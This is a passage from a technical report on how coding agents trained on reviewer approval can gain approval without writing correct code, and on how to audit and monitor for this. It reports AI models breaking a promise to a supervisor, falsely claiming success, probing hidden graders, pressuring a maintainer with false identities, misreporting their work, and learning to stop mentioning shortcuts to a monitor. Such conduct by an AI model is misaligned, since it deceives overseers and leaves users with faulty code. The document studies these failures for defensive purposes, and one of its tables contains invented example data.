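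None of this evidence shows what a model has learned to aim for. A model that scores well may be trying to do what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward, and as long as the two agree, it behaves the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two aims apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Researchers took four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from successive stages of a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. For one copy, the documents said that the automated grader rewards a certain coding style and that another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. The documents for a second copy reversed these preferences. None of the documents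 described how AI models behave, so a copy could not simply imitate what it had read.

The measure is the difference in behavior between the two copies:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

R is how often the code has feature f, G is the grader and D is the other party. Suppose a model builds lists with a one-line expression 70% of the time when it believes the grader likes this and users don't, and 40% of the time when it believes the reverse. The gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. The averages use log-odds, which keep the gap from shrinking when a habit is very common or very rare. The comparison includes D because a model that knew only the grader's preference might adopt it on the assumption that users share it.

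The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over three style choices and 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early versions of the model to the late ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set those other parties against each other. So the training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

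The increase was clearest on short Python problems. It was smaller and less certain on agentic programming exercises, which are more like the work behind a pull request. Højmark and colleagues suggest that agentic tasks may elicit less of this behavior, or that the models recalled the invented documents less often during them.

They also tested a higher-stakes choice. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each version of the model broke the promise.

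| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that follows its grader so closely will behave well if the grader rewards the right thing. For a code gate, it means that the model's good behavior depends on what the reviewer can detect.

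The method seems to measure what it is meant to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two open-weight models to reward-hack. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. The effect was weaker for Kimi K2.5, at 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. The method worked less well on a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already favored the grader.

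How far the findings apply to merge decisions is uncertain. The documents about users described a style that developers prefer and merge more often, so in this experiment the preferences of people who merge code competed with the grader's. If a company trained on merges, those people would be the grader. A model might then learn to follow them just as closely, but human reviewers disagree with each other and give little explanation for their decisions, which makes them harder to model than a fixed program. The researchers also planted the model's beliefs, whereas an agent in real training would have to work out reviewers' preferences.

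Some models look for information about how their work is graded without being prompted. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for and read the scripts that graded them. They also cite tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a hidden test suite. A reviewer's past comments on a public repository would be much easier to find.

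### Simulated users and a real maintainer

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the tool's output and rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't read a coding agent's log can't see what its tools returned.

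In another setting, modeled on therapy, only some users rewarded the chatbot for harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. This was fairly easy in the simulation because each user's description hinted at how gullible they were. Nobody has shown the same for code review, but a repository's history offers comparable hints about how carefully its maintainers check code. If an agent did careless work only in projects with lax review, an average over all projects could hide it.

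According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, a model in a July 2026 AISI test used false identities to press a software maintainer to approve its change, and the maintainer refused. This shows that a model can be willing to influence the person who approves its work, but it doesn't show that training on approval caused the behavior.

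## Measuring how well a review gate separates correct from incorrect changes

A project's approval rate doesn't show how well its reviewers tell correct changes from incorrect ones. Reviewers who approve 57% of changes at random have the same approval rate as reviewers who approve 57% after checking every line. To tell these two groups apart, someone has to determine, without relying on the reviewers, whether both the approved and rejected changes were correct.

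### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of approved changes and another of rejected changes from the same period. Leave out those that closed without a decision. Of the 480 rejected performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, Devin closed 37 itself under an inactivity rule, and 26 of those 37 threads contained no human comment.
2. Judge the version that reviewers last saw before deciding. If a reviewer spotted a fault and had it repaired, judging the first version would wrongly count the approval as a mistake.
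3. Get a reference verdict on each change, correct or incorrect, from a person or program that sees neither the outcome nor the review thread.
4. Calculate the rates below, with an interval for each.

Let A be the overall approval rate, m the correct share of the approved sample and r the correct share of the rejected sample. Then

q = A·m + (1 − A)·r

a1 = A·m ÷ q

a0 = A·(1 − m) ÷ (1 − q)

As before, q is the correct share of all submitted changes, m the correct share of merged changes, and r the correct share of rejected changes. A is the overall approval rate, a1 the approval rate for correct changes (the hit rate), and a0 the approval rate for incorrect changes (the false approval rate). If m and r are equal, a1 and a0 both equal A, and an approval carries no information about correctness. Many studies look only at merged changes, so they can measure m but not a1 or a0. A high m may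 mean that reviewers are careful, or just that the agent seldom makes mistakes, so q was already high before review.

The reference verdict will sometimes be wrong too. If it passes a share s of correct changes and a share f of incorrect ones, this formula recovers the true correct share c from the observed share o:

c = (o − f) ÷ (s − f)

If the judge mislabels approved and rejected changes at the same rate, reviewers will look worse at telling correct changes from incorrect ones than they are. Errors that the judge shares with the reviewers are more dangerous, because they make the gate look better than it is. For example, a confident description can persuade both the reviewer and the judge that a wrong change is correct.

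### Choosing a reference verdict

| Reference verdict | Cost | Usable for rejected changes? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the claim | Up to half an hour of computing per change, after setup | Yes, if both versions still run | Covers only the claim, and depends on the workload |
| Withheld tests | Someone has to write them; cheap to run afterwards | Yes | Misses faults that the tests don't reach |
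| Second blind review | A skilled reviewer's time for every change | Yes | Reviewers disagree, and may share blind spots |
| Later fixes and reverts | Weeks of waiting, plus checking which fixes are relevant | No | Misses faults that nobody noticed |
| Later edits and removal | Very low | No | Most edits don't repair anything |

Re-running works best when a change makes a measurable claim. GitHub keeps the code of a rejected pull request even after someone deletes its branch. For rejected performance fixes, Qi and colleagues gave an AI agent the old and new code, the description and the claimed figures, but not the outcome. The agent could not run seven of the 30 sampled fixes, because three needed a live database and four were very large builds. Re-running gave a clear yes or no for 19 of the other 23. But the answer can depend on the workload. The merged java-util search was 9% slower than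 the old code on the four keys in its own test, and 4.8 times faster on 600 keys. Eight of the 30 merged fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes tried.

Withheld tests, which the agent has never seen, can catch damage unrelated to the claim. Qi and colleagues generated tests for the changed lines of the merged fixes and ran them on the old and new code. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes, but in ten cases the difference was intended or harmless, so someone still had to read the results. The other 14 were the undisclosed behavior changes described earlier. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix to a rate limiter, which restricts how often each client can use a service, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

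How well two reviewers agree seems to depend a lot on what they have to decide. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), two annotators judged whether one pull request repaired a fault that an earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 of 50 pairs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), two raters had a broader task. They classified whether 25 pull requests contained suitable evidence of checking at four levels, from the requirements down to individual functions, and their kappa was 0.154. A project that pays for second reviews will probably get more from a narrow question, such as whether the change does what the task asked, than from a general one about quality.

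A language model is a cheaper judge but a risky one here. Dautovi and Wu used one for three of their four levels, and their tool matched the human labels between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the level, below the 80% they had required in advance. Some of that failure may lie in the labels, because the human raters agreed so little with each other. Dautovi and Wu also compared agents' and people's pull requests. The tool credited agents with matching evidence more often than people, but adjusting for linked issues, included tests and size removed 34% to 60% of the difference. At the level where a fixed rule decided from the files alone, the remaining difference could be chance. They conclude that the model's judgments partly reflected presentation, which a reference verdict has to ignore if it is used to check whether presentation sways reviewers.

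### A worked example with performance fixes

Few studies have checked rejected changes as well as approved ones, but Qi and colleagues re-ran some of each. Projects merged 57% of the fixes they decided on. In the re-runs, 18 of 30 merged fixes delivered the intended improvement, as did 6 of 23 rejected ones. The table below applies these rates to 1,000 fixes.

| | Delivers | Does not deliver | Total |
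|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 342 | 228 | 570 |
| Rejected | 112 | 318 | 430 |
| Total | 454 | 546 | 1,000 |

Projects merged 342 of the 454 fixes that worked, a hit rate of about 75%, and 228 of the 546 that didn't, a false approval rate of about 42%. At face value, then, projects were more likely to merge a fix if it worked.

The samples are too small for precise estimates. The 95% interval for the delivery rate is roughly 42–75% for merged fixes and 13–46% for rejected ones. With that uncertainty, the formulas give about 59–87% for a1, 30–54% for a0 and 9–58 points for discrimination. If discrimination were only 9 points, knowing that a fix was merged would be almost no help in predicting whether it works. With rates like these, a project would need about 160 changes in each sample to measure discrimination to within ten points, and about 630 to measure it to within five. At half an hour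 per change, two samples of 160 would take 160 hours of computing, which is manageable for a company that trains agents but a lot for a volunteer project.

Qi and colleagues chose and tested the two groups differently, which is a bigger problem than sample size. They decline to draw any conclusion from the difference between the groups.

| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for selection | Changed a test and was practical to run | Reported a measurement |
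| Runs of each version | 12 at each of three workload sizes | 3 on one workload |
| Standard for success | At least 5% faster, statistically clear, and consistent with any claimed figure | At least half of the claimed gain, or 1.2 times as fast if there was no figure |
| Fixes with a numerical claim | 10 of 30 | 16 of 23 |

Most merged fixes in the sample therefore only had to be measurably faster, while most rejected ones had to reach a specific figure they had claimed. Among fixes that claimed a figure, 4 of 10 merged ones and 2 of 16 rejected ones reached it. This comparison is somewhat fairer and points in the same direction, but it has even fewer cases. The results also depend on how success is defined. Three merged and four rejected fixes produced a gain, but less than the standard required. Counting them as successes lowers the hit rate from 75% to 68% and barely changes the false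 approval rate.

A fix can also deliver its speed-up and still be wrong. One rejected fix to the library browser-use made it 1.19 times as fast, but the new code found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page. Among the merged fixes, ten failed on inputs they should have handled. Between 27% and 60% of merged fixes were both faster and free of such faults, depending on how many of those ten were among the 18 that delivered their speed-up. A project that follows this procedure should decide in advance what counts as correct and apply the same checks to both samples.

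### When maintainers are stricter than tests

In March 2026, METR reported a gap in the opposite direction, where maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The main analysis used only changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and METR counted the others as rejections. The maintainers did not know who wrote each change, though they may have guessed from the style.

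METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without telling them so. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated this figure as the highest score anyone could expect from such a review and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get a corrected score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores with this correction and 34.9 points below without it. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

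Dividing by 68% is the earlier formula for c with s = 0.68 and f = 0, which assumes that maintainers wrongly reject some good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, an observed 34% would correspond to 41% of patches being good, rather than 50%, so the correction may overstate the agents' performance. The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%, but METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

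Random variation between reviews does not explain all of the 32% of human patches that the maintainers rejected. The issues were old, standards may have changed, and the maintainers had no access to their usual automated checks. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many rejections were over finishing touches. Still, a project that uses a second blind review as its reference should expect it to reject many good changes, and should estimate how many by mixing in some changes already known to be good.

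The study also shows that approval can provide information that tests do not. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' changes that had passed the tests, but 68% of the human patches, all of which had also passed. If passing the tests were all that mattered, the two rates would be about equal. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. The tests seldom failed valid patches. In a small check of 27 issues, METR found one where this had happened.

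Other rejections were for code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Those may be good reasons to refuse a change, but they don't make it incorrect. A project should record them separately. Otherwise each deserved rejection for messy code will lower the measured hit rate, and training reviewers to raise that rate could teach them to accept messy code.

The human developers had an advantage because they could revise their patches after feedback, while the agents had one attempt. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The corrected gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, so even careful reviewers apply quite different standards.

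METR's result is compatible with Qi and colleagues'. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, and they examined every change they were given. In Qi and colleagues' study, the person who had launched the agent merged many of the performance fixes within minutes. Careful reviewers can catch problems that tests miss, but a quick merge may skip even the check that a simple test would provide.

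### Fixes and edits after the merge

Tracking what happens to merged code requires no extra review, and it is the only one of these methods that can reveal faults that appear only in use. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. For 22.9% of them, a later pull request classed as a fix edited at least one of the same files. The figure dropped to 4.5% when the researchers counted only fixes that repaired something the first change had introduced. A project that counts every later fix to the same files would therefore raise about four false alarms for every correct one.

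In the same repositories and period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of people's received a verified fix within a month (odds ratio 1.62, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Neither rate is a good estimate of how many merged changes were wrong, because a fault counts only if someone notices and repairs it in that time. A change that was meant to speed up the code but didn't may never prompt a repair.

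Figures on code removal are easy to misread, although removal looks like a simpler signal. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) tracked functions and classes that pull requests had added. Among those later removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for agents' additions and 34 days for people's. But only 7.33% of the agents' additions and 4.10% of the people's were removed at all. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that the early removals may come from agents doing more documentation and test work, which changes quickly anyway. Their comparison also pools different projects, so it can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the projects where people used them.

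Studies that follow individual lines of code reach different results. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared agents' lines with people's in the same repositories and gave each pull request equal weight. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). That paper reanalyzed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined, 24 of 44 analyses found that agents' code lasted longer than people's, 19 found no difference and one found that it changed sooner. For Devin, 40 of 44 found no difference.

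Seemingly minor choices had large effects. Including third-party and generated files raised the share of people's lines that had changed from 30.1% to 50.3%, because developers replace such files wholesale. Automatic labels for why code was edited can also be wrong. In the earlier analysis, a rule meant to detect security work searched commit messages for "auth", which also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add. This made agents' code seem to need far more preventive maintenance than it did.

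Even a perfect measure of survival would be weak evidence of correctness. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four modifications fixes a defect, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The rest add features, tidy up or adapt the code to something new. Wrong code can also survive for years if nobody runs it. Survival is useful for estimating how much maintenance a project is taking on, but it would be a poor reference verdict even if it covered rejected changes.

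### Code quality and reviewers' tone

Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, can flag some faults on the day of the merge. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube, a static analysis tool, on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. It found that 190 of the fixes (15.7%) introduced at least one new issue. Nearly all of the 1,190 new issues were "code smells", such as duplicated text or overly complex functions, which make code harder to maintain. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most severe category. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program.

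Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. Their results show that problems get through review, but they can't show whether reviewers filter any out, because the study includes no rejected fixes. It also has no human-written fixes for comparison. Running the same tool on a project's rejected changes would take little effort and would fill the first gap, but the tool would still miss the most basic failure, which is a bug fix that doesn't fix the bug.

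Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Code, Less Reuse* that reviewers overlook redundant code in agents' pull requests. They compared each new function with the project's existing functions and took the highest similarity in each pull request. In the AI framework crewAI, the average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, which suggests that agents more often rewrote something they could have reused. Yet across a larger set of Python projects, an emotion classifier found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests, and more neutral or joyful language. Huang and colleagues infer that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

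The evidence for that inference is weak. The redundancy figures come from one project and the emotion data from many, and the study does not test whether reviewers were kinder to the more redundant changes. Comments on agents' work also showed more sadness. The emotion model was trained on general English, so it may misjudge technical remarks. People may also be less inclined to get angry at a machine.

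AI may have written some of the calm comments. Qi and colleagues found that a maintainer's account in crewAI had posted AI-written reviews on 220 of 283 agent pull requests. Huang and colleagues excluded comments by bots, but a filter based on accounts would not remove those reviews.

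## Detecting an agent that is gaining approval without gaining correctness

When a gate starts approving more incorrect changes, the cause may be the reviewers or the agent. Five tests can help tell which. The first reuses audits that a project may already have done, while some of the others need hundreds of extra reviews or runs of the agent. Asking the agent is easy, but its answer is weak evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

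### Comparing successive versions

The warning sign is an approval rate that rises from one version of an agent to the next while audited correctness stays flat. Suppose a company audits 200 changes from each version, picked at random from all those reviewers approved or rejected.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all changes decided | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,360 of 2,000 (68%) |
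| Correct, of changes audited | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Approved, of audited correct changes | 96 of 120 (80%) | 98 of 120 (82%) |
| Approved, of audited incorrect changes | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38 of 80 (48%) |

The audit of 200 changes makes it very unlikely that better code alone explains the 8-point rise in approval, though it can't prove that correctness stayed flat. The 95% interval for the difference in correctness runs from about −10 to +10 points. By the approval formula, better code alone raises approval by the gain in correctness times the gate's discrimination, which was 0.50 for the older version, so an 8-point rise would have needed a 16-point gain. Most of the rise came from incorrect changes, whose approval rate went up by 17.5 points (interval roughly 3 to 32).

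A rise like this can have harmless causes. For example, a newer version that explains its work more clearly could get more approvals with the same code. But a good explanation should mainly raise approval of correct changes, so the gain would appear in the third row of the table rather than the fourth.

A change in the mix of tasks can also raise approval. Among pull requests without a serious description mismatch, Gong and colleagues found that projects accepted 90% of documentation changes and 74% of bug fixes. If an agent that does only these two kinds of work went from 40% documentation to 60%, its approval rate would rise by about three points even if the agent had not changed. A shift to easier tasks can also hide a decline in the agent's performance, because easier tasks raise audited correctness.

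Tired or more trusting reviewers would approve more of everything, including work the older version of the agent submitted in the same weeks. A company can control for changes in both tasks and reviewers by running the two versions side by side and assigning incoming tasks to them at random. It should also exclude self-merges, since the approval rate rises whenever more operators merge their own agent's work.

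The audit has to test both versions the same way. When Qi and colleagues had an agent re-run rejected performance fixes, most of the failures appeared on workloads the agent had built itself. If the auditor builds a new workload for each change, a difference in results between versions may come only from the workloads.

Counting later fixes is too insensitive to replace an audit in most projects. About 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed a verified fix within a month, and detecting a rise to 5% would take some 3,900 merges per version. The count can also change when correctness has not. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merges came from the same agent, so a version that repaired fewer of its own mistakes would appear to make fewer. A checklist of warning signs can't replace the audit either, because the merges that later needed a fix looked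 nearly the same as the others at merge time. The clearest sign within a repository was the number of commits a merge had taken.

Comparing versions says nothing about a fault that the auditors miss as well, or about a habit that the older version already had.

### Checking descriptions against diffs

An agent that is learning to impress reviewers may start to describe changes that its diffs don't contain. Gong and colleagues check for this automatically with a score that rates how well a description's length, file types and wording fit the change, and they flag any total below 0.61. File types carry the most weight (0.4), so a description that fails completely on them scores at most 0.60 and is always flagged. A description that fails completely on only length or only wording can still score 0.70 and pass.

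To check the score, two people labeled 600 pull requests by hand and agreed closely (kappa 0.892). Precision, the share of flags that were right, was 0.74 (23 of 31). Recall, the share of real mismatches that the score flagged, was 0.55 (23 of 42). Because these counts are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 57–86% for precision and 40–69% for recall.

Gong and colleagues also stratified the sample by agent, task type and score level instead of drawing it purely at random. This gave them enough low-scoring cases to study, but it made mismatches more common than in ordinary use. About 5% of the sample fell below the threshold, compared with 1.7% of all the pull requests.

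When mismatches are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false. Suppose 1% of pull requests have a serious mismatch, and the score catches 55% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 pull requests, it flags 55 of the 100 with a serious mismatch and 99 of the 9,900 without one, so only 55 of the 154 flags (36%) are correct.

This example would flag 1.5% of pull requests, close to the 1.7% that Gong and colleagues flagged, so it is plausible. But a mismatch rate of 2.3% and a false alarm rate of 0.45% would also produce a flag rate of 1.7%, and then 74% of the flags would be right. The number of flags doesn't show which situation a project is in, but someone can find out by reading fifty of the flagged pull requests.

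Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, measured the same drop on a related problem, predicting which statements about a Python library a code change has made false. Running tests showed which statements were false. With an inexpensive language model, precision was 0.79 when a quarter of the statements had become false, but only 0.17 at the natural rate of 1.8%.

The same experiments suggest that language models are better checkers when asked about a specific statement than when asked a general question. When Anand asked models whether a change preserved the program's behavior, precision was around 0.3, barely better than flagging everything. When the question was whether one particular statement still held, precision was 0.79 for the inexpensive model and 0.97 for a frontier model. Giving the models the statement but keeping the general question made almost no difference. A checker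 for pull requests should therefore probably split the description into separate claims and test each one. However, each additional claim increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten claims and a 1% false alarm rate for each, nearly 10% of fully accurate descriptions would get at least one flag.

Less targeted methods do poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*CodeFuse-CommitEval*, 2025) altered some commit messages and asked six open language models to spot them. On average, the models caught 86% of the altered messages but also flagged 36% of the accurate ones. At those rates, if 1% of messages were wrong, about 2% of the flagged messages would be wrong. The models did best when a message named the wrong file or component and worst when it misstated the purpose of the change, which is more likely to fool a reviewer.

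Another approach turns the description and the diff into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar they are. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, did this for merged pull requests and got an average similarity of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. The agents' average is mildly reassuring, but half of their scores fell between 0.91 and 0.96, which makes it hard to pick out descriptions that don't match their diffs. In Gong and colleagues' validation, a similar method flagged 60% of all pull requests, and about 8% of those flags were correct.

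Even an accurate comparison of a description with its diff misses many false claims. Gong and colleagues counted partly misleading descriptions as acceptable, so one false sentence among ten true ones would not be counted. Many false claims are also about results, which a diff doesn't show. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the main repository and reported "Done", but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. In 56 other claims, agents treated a narrower check as proof that a feature worked, for instance by inferring from a test with a simulated client that a program would start properly.

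Comparing the agent's description of its work with its log catches some of these cases. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. A simple program can list the files an agent never opened. Runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss planted defects, so this check gives some evidence about the quality of the work as well as the honesty of the report.

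### Swapping the description

Neither of these checks measures whether the descriptions changed anyone's mind. An experiment can. Reviewers judge the same diffs, but each diff comes at random with the agent's original description, a neutral one or none. Auditors have already established which changes are correct, and no reviewer sees the same diff twice. These results are invented:

| | Original description | Neutral description | No description |
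|---|---|---|---|
| Correct changes approved | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Incorrect changes approved | 48% | 33% | 31% |

Here the agent's own wording raises approval by two points for correct changes and 15 points for incorrect ones. If it had raised approval of correct changes and lowered approval of incorrect ones, the descriptions would be helping reviewers. Detecting a 15-point difference takes about 165 reviews of incorrect changes with each kind of description. At ten minutes a review, that is around 55 hours for the original and neutral versions alone. It takes more if a few reviewers do all the work, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar.

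This only shows that persuasive writing can affect the gate's verdicts. To learn whether the agent has become more persuasive, the company has to compare versions. The neatest way is to have the newer version write descriptions for the older version's diffs. The code is then identical, so any difference in verdicts comes from the descriptions.

The neutral description is hard to write because, if it leaves out useful information, approval may fall for a good reason. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analyzed 80,000 pull requests for eight elements that writing guides recommend. Stating what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of acceptance, while developers said they valued the purpose and an explanation of the code. A neutral version should keep elements like these and drop only unsupported claims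 and promotional language. Every reviewer, including those given no description, should also see the original task. Otherwise, the experiment will partly measure confusion about what the change is for.

Reviewers who know they are being studied may read the diff more carefully than usual, which would make the effect look too small. The experiment also can't detect persuasion that works through the code itself. Wen and colleagues' evaluators saw no description, and their false approval rate still rose by 18 percentage points.

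Where an automated reviewer can approve changes, it is practical to repeat the same experiment thousands of times. *Under the Influence* (2026), which studies how vigilant language models are, includes a similar set-up. One model sees several pull requests and writes a sentence or two urging the reviewer to merge a particular one, and it is encouraged to use both emotion and logic. The experiment's results would hold only for the reviewing model, not for people.

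### Changing what the agent expects of its reviewer

An agent that works for approval has less reason to be careful when it expects a careless reviewer. To test for this, a company can give the agent the same task twice, in identical copies of a repository, and change only one sentence of the instructions. It tells the agent in one copy that the reviewer runs a thorough set of private tests, and in the other that the reviewer normally reads the description and merges within a few minutes. The company then runs its own withheld tests on both results and compares how correct the code is, which checks the agent ran and whether it reported its work truthfully.

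If the agent writes worse code when it expects little scrutiny, its care depends on the chance of being caught. With about 400 attempts for each kind of reviewer, the company could detect a drop in correctness from 60% to 50%. Spreading the attempts over many tasks is better than repeating a few tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The results to measure are false claims and broken edge cases, because some other adaptation is reasonable. A person told that a colleague reads only descriptions would write a fuller description, and an agent might take the same statement as a request to do so. Similarly, an agent told to expect private tests might spend longer on testing. Neither statement can sensibly be read as a request for false claims or broken edge cases.

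A null result is weaker evidence, because the agent may not believe the sentence or may recognize the set-up as a test. Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs through training documents rather than instructions partly for this reason. A more natural version of the test would change the repository's history so that reviewers of past pull requests either asked searching questions or approved quickly. Even then, the test detects only behavior that adapts to the reviewer. Training can make a confident closing paragraph more common even if the model hasn't learned why it works, and an agent with that habit would write the paragraph for every reviewer.

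### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company that can read it may find a plan to take a shortcut stated openly. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Reading a model's internal activity is less proven, and detectors built on planted deception failed on Wen and colleagues' models.

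A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning will raise false alarms, because a conscientious agent may also think "the reviewer will want a test for this." It will also miss cases in which the reasoning contains no plan to mislead the reviewer. For example, an agent can write that it will now summarize its work and then produce a false summary.

It is uncertain how long the method will stay useful. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggests that they would struggle to hide things there. But *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control than OpenAI's models, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for measuring control did not exist yet. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026)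 found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control, and that some changes help models reason without writing anything down. Control and unwritten reasoning are both imperfect measures of how easily someone can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

Training can also directly remove evidence of shortcuts, as Google discovered by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related wording fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

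Google's full safety report, which Cheng quotes, adds that solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Although total shortcuts would have risen 26%, a monitor that flagged every open mention would have shown a 10% improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement.

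The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analyzed it afterwards rather than designing it as an experiment. But in a similar run, after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

If a company penalizes a model in training for the shortcuts its monitor finds, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Not mentioning them may well be easier to learn, since it only requires different wording, while avoiding shortcuts requires solving the task. The mismatch score has the same problem. An agent penalized for low scores could write the tests it had claimed to write, or it could stop mentioning tests.

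A company can still act on a monitor's findings without turning them into a reward. It can investigate the flagged runs and fix whatever led training to reward the shortcut. But it should be wary of retraining repeatedly until the monitor finds nothing, because that also selects for agents the monitor can't catch, though more slowly than using the findings as a reward would. If the company keeps at least one check out of both training and the choice between versions, it has a way to notice whether this has happened.

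## Designing rewards, audits and contribution rules that favor correct changes

A company whose agent gains approval without writing more correct code can replace reviewers' verdicts with another reward signal, or keep the verdicts but change when people give them and which of the agent's actions they affect. A project that only receives pull requests has no say in how companies train agents, but it can decide which pull requests its reviewers see and what evidence those pull requests must include.

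The table compares five alternatives to rewarding an agent for each approval.

| Reward | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld tests | Presentation no longer pays | A working test environment for every task | Anything the tests miss; looking up the answer |
| Outcomes after the merge | Counts faults that appear only in use | Weeks of delay, and few failures to learn from | Code that nobody runs or dares to edit |
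| Penalties for false claims | Makes overclaiming risky | A check of every claim | Vague claims, or none |
| Ratings after the consequences are known | Reviewers don't have to predict | Running or simulating the consequences | Faults that the simulation never triggers |
| Approval of each step, with no credit for later steps | Removes the gain from rigging a later evaluation | Many more judgments, and the loss of good ideas that the overseer can't follow | Persuading the overseer within one step |

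### Withheld tests

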